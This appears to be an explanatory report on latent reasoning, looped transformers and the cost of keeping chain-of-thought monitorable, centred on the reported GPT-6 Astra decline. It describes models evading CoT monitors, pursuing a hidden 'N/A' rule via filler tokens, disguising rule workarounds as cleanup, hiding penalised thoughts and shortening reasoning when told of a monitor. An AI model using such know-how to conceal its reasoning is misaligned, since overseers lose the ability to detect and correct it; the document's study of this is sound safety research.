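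A model could use the extra capacity to consider several possibilities at once. In a maze, a written CoT would try corridors one by one or list them all, while a vector might represent several together. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of this parallel search in Coconut, an early latent-reasoning design. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), cites a theoretical result that high certainty helps latent reasoning execute steps precisely but inhibits exploration. A model that considers many corridors at once may therefore follow each one less reliably.

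### Text as working memory

Korbak and colleagues' argument that some tasks require a CoT also explains what latent reasoning could add. Suppose that one pass through the layers can perform at most d dependent steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A task with D such steps then needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{D}{d} \right\rceil - 1$$

written results between passes. With 12 steps and room for four per pass, the model has to write something down twice. With room for eight it has to do so once, and with room for twelve it can answer immediately. Real models have no fixed d, since some steps are harder than others, but the same reasoning applies. A model that could feed vectors back to its lower layers would need no text in between.

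Korbak and colleagues call the chain of thought a form of working memory. Their "externalized reasoning property" is that transformers must use it for sufficiently difficult tasks and that people can understand it by default. Only the first part follows from the architecture, because a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. They think many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, probably require long reasoning, but they leave the question open. They also expect the property to hold for fewer tasks as models become able to do more in their activations.

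*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested models on chains of ownership, in which they had to follow links from one name to the next. On six-link chains, models from the Kimi, GLM and Haiku families scored 95–100% when they could reason in writing and 35–48% when they couldn't. Other models could manage six links without writing, and their accuracy without a CoT fell to 50–62% only when the chains were lengthened to 15 links. Every model therefore needed to reason in writing once the chains were long enough, but a monitor can't assume that a task which forces one model to write will force another to.

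### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Baherwani and colleagues looked for reasoning that leaves no trace in a model's words. They told 13 models to answer immediately, after ten solved examples. They then repeated the test with filler before each answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem. These are the results for five of the models on sums with five to seven nested operations and on products of four-digit numbers:

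| Model | Sums without filler | Sums with filler | Products without filler | Products with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved far more, from 61.7% to 91.7% on the sums. But the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves through its interface, and they warn that this may have biased the result.

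The gains from filler don't contradict Korbak and colleagues. Because the filler is fixed in advance, nothing the model computes in its top layer can get back to the bottom one. Filler lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. Extra calculation also doesn't fully explain the gains. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the benefit survived when the researchers stopped the filler from drawing on the question, so the filler can't have been helping by working on it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that gains grew with the filler's length at first, then levelled off and declined. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that filler helps much less than an ordinary CoT.

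They next tested whether filler could help a model pursue a hidden goal. The instructions told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of a product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, while its accuracy on the other products held up. The hidden computation is real but may be very small, because a product is odd only when both factors are odd, which the model can tell from their last digits. Filler did not significantly help with two more complicated rules, and training the model to strengthen the effect mostly failed too.

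Ordinary models can therefore already do some reasoning without words, and developers don't have to give up a legible CoT to get it. However, as models become more capable and do more of their reasoning outside the CoT, the CoT may become less useful to a monitor, even if every word remains readable.

### The costs of feeding back a vector

When a transformer learns from an existing text, it can process all the tokens in parallel, because every input is already in the text. A latent-reasoning model feeds its own vectors back in as input, so it has to finish each one before starting the next. A thousand vectors therefore take a thousand passes in sequence, where a thousand written tokens would take one, and much of a modern chip sits idle. Training data is also missing. Models learn to reason in words partly from text by people who do, but there is no similar record of human thought in vector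 form. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives this as a reason why developers can't yet let a model loop until it has solved a problem.

The first disadvantage matters less in reinforcement learning, where a model has to write its CoT one token at a time anyway. The author of the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* therefore expects recurrent designs to become more practical as developers spend more of their computing on reinforcement learning. But this kind of training has a difficulty of its own. In its basic form, RLVR adjusts the model in the direction

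$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(o,a)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,]$$

which requires a probability for everything the model wrote. If the model gave "408" a 20% chance and the attempt succeeded, training raises that chance. A vector that the network simply computes has no alternatives and so no such probability. The developer has to send the correction back through the whole chain of vectors or make the vectors partly random. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, take the second course. They also add rewards for intermediate steps, because a single reward for the final answer gives the model little guidance.

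The third drawback is that reasoning without words is harder to debug. In the postage example, an engineer who reads "I can't find the pricing rule" knows what to fix. If the same thought were stored as 4,096 numbers, the engineer would need a tool to interpret it. Such tools are improving. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers can interpret and steer latent vectors in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains an Anthropic tool that describes a model's activations in English. One module writes the description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from it, and training rewards a close match. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions often included a suspicion of being tested that was missing from the CoT. That makes the tool useful to auditors, but an engineer would be relying on another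 model's translation, which could be wrong in ways that are hard to check.

### Continuous thought

Coconut, from 2024, is the best-known design that feeds back the hidden state. Its training started with written CoTs and replaced them with vectors one segment at a time, so the model first learned the reasoning in words. A related method from the same year gradually removed the written steps without feeding anything back. Baherwani and colleagues cite it as scoring over 50% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with no visible reasoning. This showed that small models could absorb short calculations, but not whether the method would work on problems that take a current model many pages.

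More recent work removes some of the obstacles. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on progressively harder problems and graded only its answers, so the model needed no written CoTs to copy. Their method matched or beat latent-reasoning methods that did need intermediate steps. The tasks were addition, determining whether two points in a network are connected, and determining whether a string has an odd number of ones. These tasks have simple, regular solutions, and the comparison was with other latent methods.

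In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) took ordinary language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and replaced the output layer with a much smaller component during reasoning, so each step needed less computation. The models became more likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, for every k the researchers tried. The reduction in computation would probably be smaller in larger models, because the vocabulary's share of the parameters usually falls as the rest of the network grows. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, that share is about a quarter.

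Zou and colleagues report that Latent Thought Flow beats both written CoT and other latent methods. Their main figures, 9.5% higher accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning, are average improvements over the other latent methods, so they don't measure what a model gains by reasoning without words. None of these studies makes the comparison needed to estimate the alignment tax, which would give two large models the same computing budgets for training and use, have one reason in text and the other in vectors, and test both on long tasks.

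### Looping through the layers

Researchers have tested another approach, the looped transformer, at larger scale. This kind of model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each token through some of its layers more than once before producing the next token. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 blocks of layers twice, so each token gets 44 blocks' worth of processing. The model can still write an ordinary CoT, but it does more computation between tokens.

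Looping saves memory because the model stores 22 blocks instead of 44, but it needs about as much computation as 44 different blocks would, and just as large a key-value cache. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model too little to justify the extra computation. An earlier model, Huginn, used many more loops. Its developers placed four looped blocks between two initial and two final ones, and trained it with a varying number of loops. At 32 loops, the eight stored blocks give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 blocks of processing. Raschka reports that Huginn's score on a commonsense test levelled off after about eight loops, while its arithmetic and programming kept improving. In another study he describes, looping didn't help models store more facts but did improve their multi-step maths.

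The most careful comparison of compute is *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups. They ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation. They then added parameters elsewhere so that the looped models nearly matched ordinary ones in computation per token, total size and cache size. They tested four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary. The looped models needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute to predict text equally well, and their advantage on benchmarks was largest for code.

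In Leike's unit, applied to training instead of use, a developer who refused to loop would pay a tax of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.068} - 1 \approx 7\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{1-0.18} - 1 \approx 22\%$$

This 7–22% saving is far less than the "50% to 90% less computing power" that Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, attributes to unnamed studies. A comparison that ignores the compute used by the extra passes can easily produce a larger figure. Both of the models compared produce text, so a developer could take the saving and keep a written CoT, which means the 7–22% isn't a tax on legibility.

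The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, tests the bandwidth argument more directly. It feeds the previous hidden state back along with the chosen word, so the model gets the vector and keeps the text. By Raschka's account, a 1-billion-parameter version wrote shorter CoTs on competition maths with equal or better accuracy. The CoTs were no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't check whether adding layers would have had the same effect. If the vector held thousands of times as much usable information as the word, the benefit should have been larger and more durable, though a small model may not have learned to use it.

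### What OpenAI is reported to have deployed

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and Pachocki's figure would also fit a model that doesn't loop but has more layers. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relays TechCrunch's account of the report, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

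Astra still writes a CoT, which OpenAI monitors. One frontier developer has reportedly deployed a limited form of latent reasoning, but none is known to have replaced the written CoT with vectors. If Pachocki's figure is right, looping adds no more hidden depth than a developer could get by adding layers. A 32-layer model that runs through all its layers twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model.

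OpenAI found that Astra could evade its CoT monitors when instructed to in tests, but OpenAI saw no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, emphasises that Astra can do much more without any CoT than its predecessor could. Looping may have contributed to this improvement, but better training may have too. Raschka notes that the decline in monitorability is mostly associated with shorter and less informative CoTs, which more capable models tend to write anyway.

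Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries that the number of loops could be a dial, set low for now but easy to turn up. Whether turning it up would pay is uncertain. The largest looped model in the literature summary that *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes, a 20-billion-parameter model called Loopie, uses only two loops, compared with 32 in the much smaller Huginn. (An AI model wrote that summary, and the post's author hadn't read most of the papers.)

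Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. Fabien Roger proposed one definition under which a model still relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in sequence without putting the result into words. He estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, considers such limits far too loose. The computational complexity theorists he consulted told him that a limit on depth gives little assurance unless it is very low.

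Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns an idea from Google DeepMind into a measure of how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood asks AI companies to publish externally verified information of this kind. The number of loops alone may not be enough, because *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that the limit on unwritten reasoning could fail if the loops share one key-value cache. The first loop on a new token could then read what the last loop computed for an earlier token, so results would return to lower layers without passing through a word. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache, which halved its size, but went back to separate caches because the model performed worse. Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture,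 and one of the most useful would be how it handles its cache.

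## The price of monitorability when a model is run

Architecture limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing, but developers also influence how much it writes on each run by choosing its size and reasoning effort. A small model that reasons at length may solve the same problems as a large one that writes little, and it gives a monitor more to read, but it may need more computation per answer. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off in their December 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*.

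### Scoring a monitor

In each of their tests, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The researchers already know the right answer. Some tests add a hint or other material to the prompt, and the monitor must work out whether the addition changed the model's answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which human experts have listed, and the monitor must identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor must detect behaviour that the researchers can check reliably, such as cheating on a coding task. The suite has 13 evaluations with a total of 24 task environments.

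The researchers score the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 95% of honest ones has a g-mean² of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because, if one run in a hundred involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, even though its g-mean² is zero.

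The score doesn't depend on how common the misbehaviour is, so it is a poor guide to the monitor's workload in real use. If 10 runs in 10,000 involve cheating, the monitor that scored 0.76 catches 8 of them and raises about 500 false alarms, which someone has to review.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models of 2025 were fairly easy to monitor by this measure. In almost every test, a monitor that read the CoT did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. However, a good average can hide misbehaviour that monitors mostly miss. The monitors did very badly on Scruples, a set of everyday moral dilemmas that tests whether a model bends its judgement to please the user (sycophancy).

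### A smaller model that writes more

To find out how monitorability varies with model size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute covered a roughly hundredfold range, then used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same maths, science and coding problems. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that reached the same average score on science questions, competition maths and programming contests.

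Among models with equal scores, smaller ones that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor than larger ones that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can work out more in its activations before it has to write anything down. This result wasn't certain in advance, because a small model might have made poorer use of its CoT.

OpenAI applies the term monitorability tax to two related quantities. One is the extra computing that the smaller model needs to match the larger one. The other is the capability a developer gives up by spending that computing on the smaller model instead of letting the larger one reason for longer. Some invented figures illustrate both. The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens per task,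 and a model with 100 billion needs 6,000 tokens to reach the same score of 68%. In Leike's unit, the tax is

$$\frac{100 \times 6{,}000}{400 \times 1{,}000} - 1 = 0.5$$

or 50%. If the developer spent the same amount on the large model, it could write 1,500 tokens, and its score might rise to 70%. Measured as capability, the tax is those two points.

OpenAI's summary of the research describes the capability loss as slight and the gain in monitorability as large, but gives no figure for either. The researchers trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes was noticeably out of line with the rest, so chance may account for some of the pattern. The capability tests also resembled the training problems, so the trade-off could be worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time. In the example, the small model has to write six times as many tokens one after another,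 so even if it writes each token twice as fast, the user waits three times as long.

The exchange also works only on tasks that a smaller model can do. If a developer needs the best result the large model can achieve at its highest reasoning effort, smaller models may be unable to match it however long they reason. The developer then has to choose between the result and the more informative CoT. The tax could therefore be small for routine work and large for the hardest research problems, where developers may also most want a monitor.

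For much office work, the extra computing would cost little compared with people's time. If a run of the large model costs 40 cents, a 50% tax adds 20 cents, the cost of 12 seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour. But when a company classifies millions of emails automatically, no employee's time is involved, and the same tax could raise the company's main expense by half.

The benefit goes mostly to automated monitors. The small model's 6,000 tokens are about 4,500 English words, which would take a person nearly 20 minutes to read, compared with about five for the large model's 1,500 tokens. A user looking for a fault might prefer the shorter CoT, so a gain in monitorability doesn't necessarily raise the repair rate in the earlier break-even example.

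### What the monitor costs

Running the monitor also takes compute. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning models monitored better when they reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could see the CoT than when it saw only actions and answers. A readable CoT therefore lets a developer get more out of each dollar spent on monitoring, which offsets part of the tax.

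Questioning the model afterwards takes less compute. OpenAI's researchers kept the original CoT and answer in the model's context and asked questions like "Did you do something sketchy?" In results they call preliminary, this generally made o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort, and asking repeatedly helped further. The monitor gained less when it saw only the model's reply and not the new CoT, so the new CoT contained useful information that the reply left out. A developer needs to spend the extra compute only when a run looks suspicious.

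These costs can go into one calculation. Let C be the cost of running the cheapest model that does the job, C′ the cost of the more monitorable one, M the cost of the monitor and F the cost of follow-up questions, which the developer asks on a share f of runs. Then

$$\text{tax} = \frac{C' + M + fF}{C} - 1$$

With C′ at 1.5 times C, a monitor that costs a fifth of C, and follow-up questions that cost 0.3 C on 5% of runs, the tax is 71.5%. Not all of this is due to readability, since a developer whose model reasoned unreadably would still need a monitor for its actions, and might need a more expensive one.

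OpenAI already monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for customers, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the safety work on the model. OpenAI doesn't say how much compute the monitoring takes.

### How training changes monitorability

A developer could avoid some of these costs if ordinary training made models easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. They had reasons to expect a decline, including length limits, random drift, and the possibility that a model finds it easier to earn rewards if it avoids lines of thought that lead to undesirable outcomes. OpenAI cautions that the evidence comes from only two runs and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

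Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined the early rise in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained copies of each with RLVR on different kinds of problems and used g-mean² to measure how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints. The instruction-following problems asked the models to satisfy constraints that a program can check. The gains below are averages over both models on science, code and some general-knowledge tests:

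| Training problems | Gain in g-mean², first 300 steps | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are the best results from the first 300 steps, so they are slightly too high if the scores are noisy. The choice of problems still made a clear difference, and part of the gain from maths training later disappeared.

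The link between capability and monitorability was weak and changed with the model and the subject. On maths, the two rose together in the smaller model and moved in opposite directions in Qwen3-4B. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off, at least in small models, but Xiong and colleagues also found cases where training improved one and worsened the other. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made it much easier to monitor but substantially worse at other tasks. In another experiment, raising its response limit during maths training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens improved its performance slightly but lowered its average g-mean² from 0.36 to 0.29.

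That result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that longer CoTs are easier to monitor, because the two studies changed different things. OpenAI made finished models reason for longer, while Xiong and colleagues gave a model more room to reason during training, which they suggest encourages rambling, redundant reasoning. A developer might therefore do best to train with a tight limit and raise the reasoning effort afterwards, though neither study tested that combination.

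Monitorability was lowest after training on hard problems. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training on problems it usually got wrong, and 0.39 after training on easy ones. It also performed much worse after the hard problems, probably because it found too few correct answers to learn from, so a developer would have gained nothing by accepting lower monitorability.

Xiong and colleagues warn that g-mean² may make models seem more monitorable than they are. As the score rose, the models attended more to the prompt and, when producing their final answers, less to the reasoning. A model could mention a hint because it reads the prompt more closely, while its reasoning still has little effect on its answer. To check this, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a CoT and looked at whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with g-mean² for Qwen3-4B, but less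 consistently for the smaller model.

A developer may have to forgo the alternative of training against what the monitor finds in order to keep the monitor useful. Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad thoughts during training can teach a model to hide them.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full report on the model's safety tests, gives results from a slightly expanded version of the suite that Guan and colleagues developed. At most CoT lengths, a monitor that read only the CoT scored lower on Astra than on Sol, and so did a monitor that saw everything, the kind OpenAI uses on customers' traffic. A monitor that saw only actions and answers scored higher on Astra.

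OpenAI attributes most of the decline in CoT monitorability to shorter CoTs, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also writes empty or nearly empty CoTs more often than Sol. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra's CoTs are much shorter than Sol's, it scored lower in almost every environment. When OpenAI compared CoTs of the same length, most of the gap disappeared for longer CoTs. A developer can therefore recover much of the lost monitorability by running Astra at a higher reasoning effort. This is another form of the monitorability tax, because it uses up some of the compute that shorter CoTs save. Astra seemed unable to make itself easier to monitor when OpenAI instructed it to.

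Some of the loss remains even in long CoTs. In one health test, an addition to the prompt changes Astra's answers, but its CoT justifies them with reasons that appear unrelated to the addition. A test of destructive actions shows a similar pattern. In short CoTs on coding tasks that can't be done honestly, Astra often describes a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly calls it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

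The improvement for monitors that see only actions and answers is partly real. In the same health test, Astra's final answers mention the addition more often than Sol's do. But in a test where the models had to secretly leak confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them less well. OpenAI also found that some of the other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

The monitor in these tests was Sol itself, which may find its own style of reasoning easier to follow than Astra's. That could exaggerate the decline, but it can't explain the missing text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found changes that would make Astra harder to monitor. It measured how well each model solved maths problems without any CoT, expressed as the time people need for problems that the model gets right half the time. It also tested how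 often the models could obey instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The last row gives OpenAI's own results on a test of that kind:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths without a CoT (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed instructions about the CoT (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for CoTs of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

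AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI's researchers could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's and more often unclear. They had little time and didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

OpenAI argues that the decline is tolerable because Astra misbehaves less often. *Astra is hard to monitor*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, objects that some of the evidence for Astra's better alignment comes from reading its CoT. The objection doesn't affect tests based on Astra's actions, but it shows that a less informative CoT also makes the developer less sure of everything it has used the CoT to establish.

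### A price of capability or of training?

If monitorability declined because Astra is more capable, developers will face a similar choice with every stronger model. If particular training choices caused the decline, OpenAI might be able to reverse it without giving up much.

OpenAI mostly favours the first explanation. Tomek Korbak, one of its researchers, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence and rules out direct training pressure on the CoT and the change of architecture. A model that can solve a problem without writing has less need to write out its reasoning, and across several generations of OpenAI's models, those that could do more without a CoT could also control their CoTs better. The experiment with models of different sizes fits this account, and so does a similar decline at Google DeepMind, which describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors. However,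 size, data and training methods all change between generations, so a correlation across a few generations can't isolate the effect of capability.

The strongest evidence that training gave Astra more control over its CoT is that this ability grew during reinforcement learning, whereas in earlier models it shrank. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, reported that none of 13 reasoning models could obey instructions about its CoT more than 15.4% of the time, and that reinforcement learning weakened this ability. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, it fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of training. If greater intelligence from pretraining fully explained Astra's ability, Astra should have had it before reinforcement learning began. Something in that stage of training seems to have strengthened it.

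Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, suggests what that might be. OpenAI tries not to supervise its models' reasoning. But models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages and tool calls. The same network writes both the supervised messages and the unsupervised CoT, so habits it learns in one could spread to the other. Pachocki also mentions that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without words, so his list includes causes of both kinds.

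*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for capability alone to explain. It estimates that Astra's general ability should have given it a score of 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's maths test, but it scored 30.9. That estimate is one person's extrapolation, and the possible leak of test problems weakens it. The post also notes that the decline was concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those for destructive actions and sabotage. OpenAI's comparison of CoTs of equal length partly answers this, because much of the gap in the sabotage test disappeared in longer CoTs. But greater efficiency can't be the only reason Astra's CoTs are short, because OpenAI found that telling Astra about a CoT monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

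The post also proposes other causes. Astra's pretraining data may include many accounts of companies reading their models' CoTs, or OpenAI may have accidentally rewarded or penalised the CoT, as Anthropic did with some of its models. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the CoT took place. It also states in the system card that it is confident the new architecture doesn't explain Astra's control over its CoT. That statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to solve problems without a CoT, which extra loops could plausibly improve.

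On this evidence, the shorter CoTs seem to result at least partly from greater capability, and a developer can undo much of their effect by paying for longer reasoning. Astra's growing control over its CoT seems to come more from training. OpenAI could test this by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one with supervised messages mixed into its reasoning and one without, and comparing their monitorability at equal capability. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse the change in future runs.

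OpenAI has also said that it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. Pachocki expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. A developer that keeps to a limit on lost monitorability has to delay releasing a stronger model that it can't monitor, which adds to what Leike called the time-to-deployment tax. A more monitorable model with a slightly lower score could then be worth more to the developer, because it could go on sale sooner.

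## What people gain from reading a model's reasoning

An earlier release would benefit the developer, but nostalgebraist's claim was about users. A direct test of that claim would give two groups the same model for the same real work, let only one group read the CoT, and compare the results and the hours spent. The studies below instead use short tasks or examine one part of the work, such as noticing that an answer is wrong, so they are indirect evidence about a surplus in deployment.

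### Judging answers that users can't check

The most relevant experiment tested people who had to decide whether to trust an answer they couldn't work out themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly, on top of a $3 fee. Five groups of 25 people saw different material beside the answer:

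| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| R1's raw CoT | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the CoT | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Another model's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Another model's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

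In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw CoT accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that CoTs persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the raw CoT also told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, which the paper recommends. The summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less than the two-sided arguments, which the paper describes as the only material that did both.

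The experiment is too small to rank the five kinds of material, since each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments. Across right and wrong answers, participants with the CoT judged 60.4% correctly, compared with 53.8% for participants with only the answer. That gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Participants with the CoT also accepted right answers more often, and that difference is less likely to be chance, at a little over two standard errors.

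If the estimates are accurate, the CoT made participants less likely to reject good answers, which does little for the repair rate. Users have to notice a failure before they can repair it, and participants caught 46% of the wrong answers with or without the CoT. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 tasks right and its users behave like these participants. They would reject about 36 good answers without the CoTs and about 23 with them, and redo that work unnecessarily. Either way, they would accept about five of the ten bad answers. People who know that a model is usually right would probably accept more answers of both kinds, so the real numbers would differ. But on this evidence, a visible CoT saves time without reducing the number of errors users accept, and the break-even calculation depended mainly on users repairing more failures.

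Participants probably didn't read the CoTs closely. Palod and colleagues expected the whole session to last about 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), R1's CoTs averaged at least 3,783 tokens, or about 2,800 words, which would take a person around 12 minutes to read. Those tests used other problems, but if R1 wrote at similar length here, participants must have skimmed. A user with more at stake might read properly and catch more errors, but this would take perhaps ten extra minutes per answer.

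The effect of the CoT also depended on how well people knew the subject. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given time, the CoT raised the share of correct judgments from 47.4% to 61.7%. Among those who said they already knew the answer, the share was lower with the CoT (63.6%) than without any explanation (80.0%). There were few such cases, so the apparent harm may be noise, but people who can check an answer directly have little need of the reasoning.

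### Convincing reasoning and informative reasoning

After each problem, participants said whether the material had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found the raw CoT helpful 56.5% of the time, the lowest figure, and the one-sided argument 83% of the time, the highest. Yet the model that wrote the one-sided argument had no part in producing the answer, and its readers accepted more wrong answers than readers of any other material. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also reports that people find summaries and after-the-fact explanations of R1's reasoning easier to understand than the raw text. Text that people like to read may therefore be worse for checking an answer than the raw CoT.

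Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called the CoT helpful, compared with 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues don't report how often the answers were wrong in each case, but their other figures imply about 45% for the helpful CoTs and 56% for the unhelpful ones. Participants therefore read too much into an unhelpful CoT, which was only a weak sign of a wrong answer. The warning was still useful, because they judged 66.7% of the answers correctly after an unhelpful CoT and only 55.8% after a helpful one. Training a model to write smoother reasoning could remove this warning without improving the answers.

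An earlier experiment on ordinary explanations is consistent with this. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A raw CoT often contains inconsistencies that the final answer leaves out, so readers may gain more by looking for them than by reading the CoT as an argument.

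Reading a model's reasoning can also lead people to give less weight to what they know and the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with an AI system's advice. In the second phase, they also had information about "personality fit" that they knew the AI lacked. They followed the advice in 77.3% of these decisions when shown no reasoning, 81.3% when shown brief reasoning, and 81.7% when shown extensive reasoning. With reasoning, they therefore departed from the advice about a fifth less often, even though this was the phase in which they had most reason to do so. In the first phase, when they had no private information, the reasoning raised agreement by only two points, from 88.7% to 90.7%.

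The model's advice may have been right in some of the additional cases where people agreed with it, so more agreement isn't always worse. But professionals often have information the model lacks, such as what a client said on the phone last week. Since brief and extensive reasoning had the same effect, showing users a summary instead of the full CoT probably wouldn't protect them.

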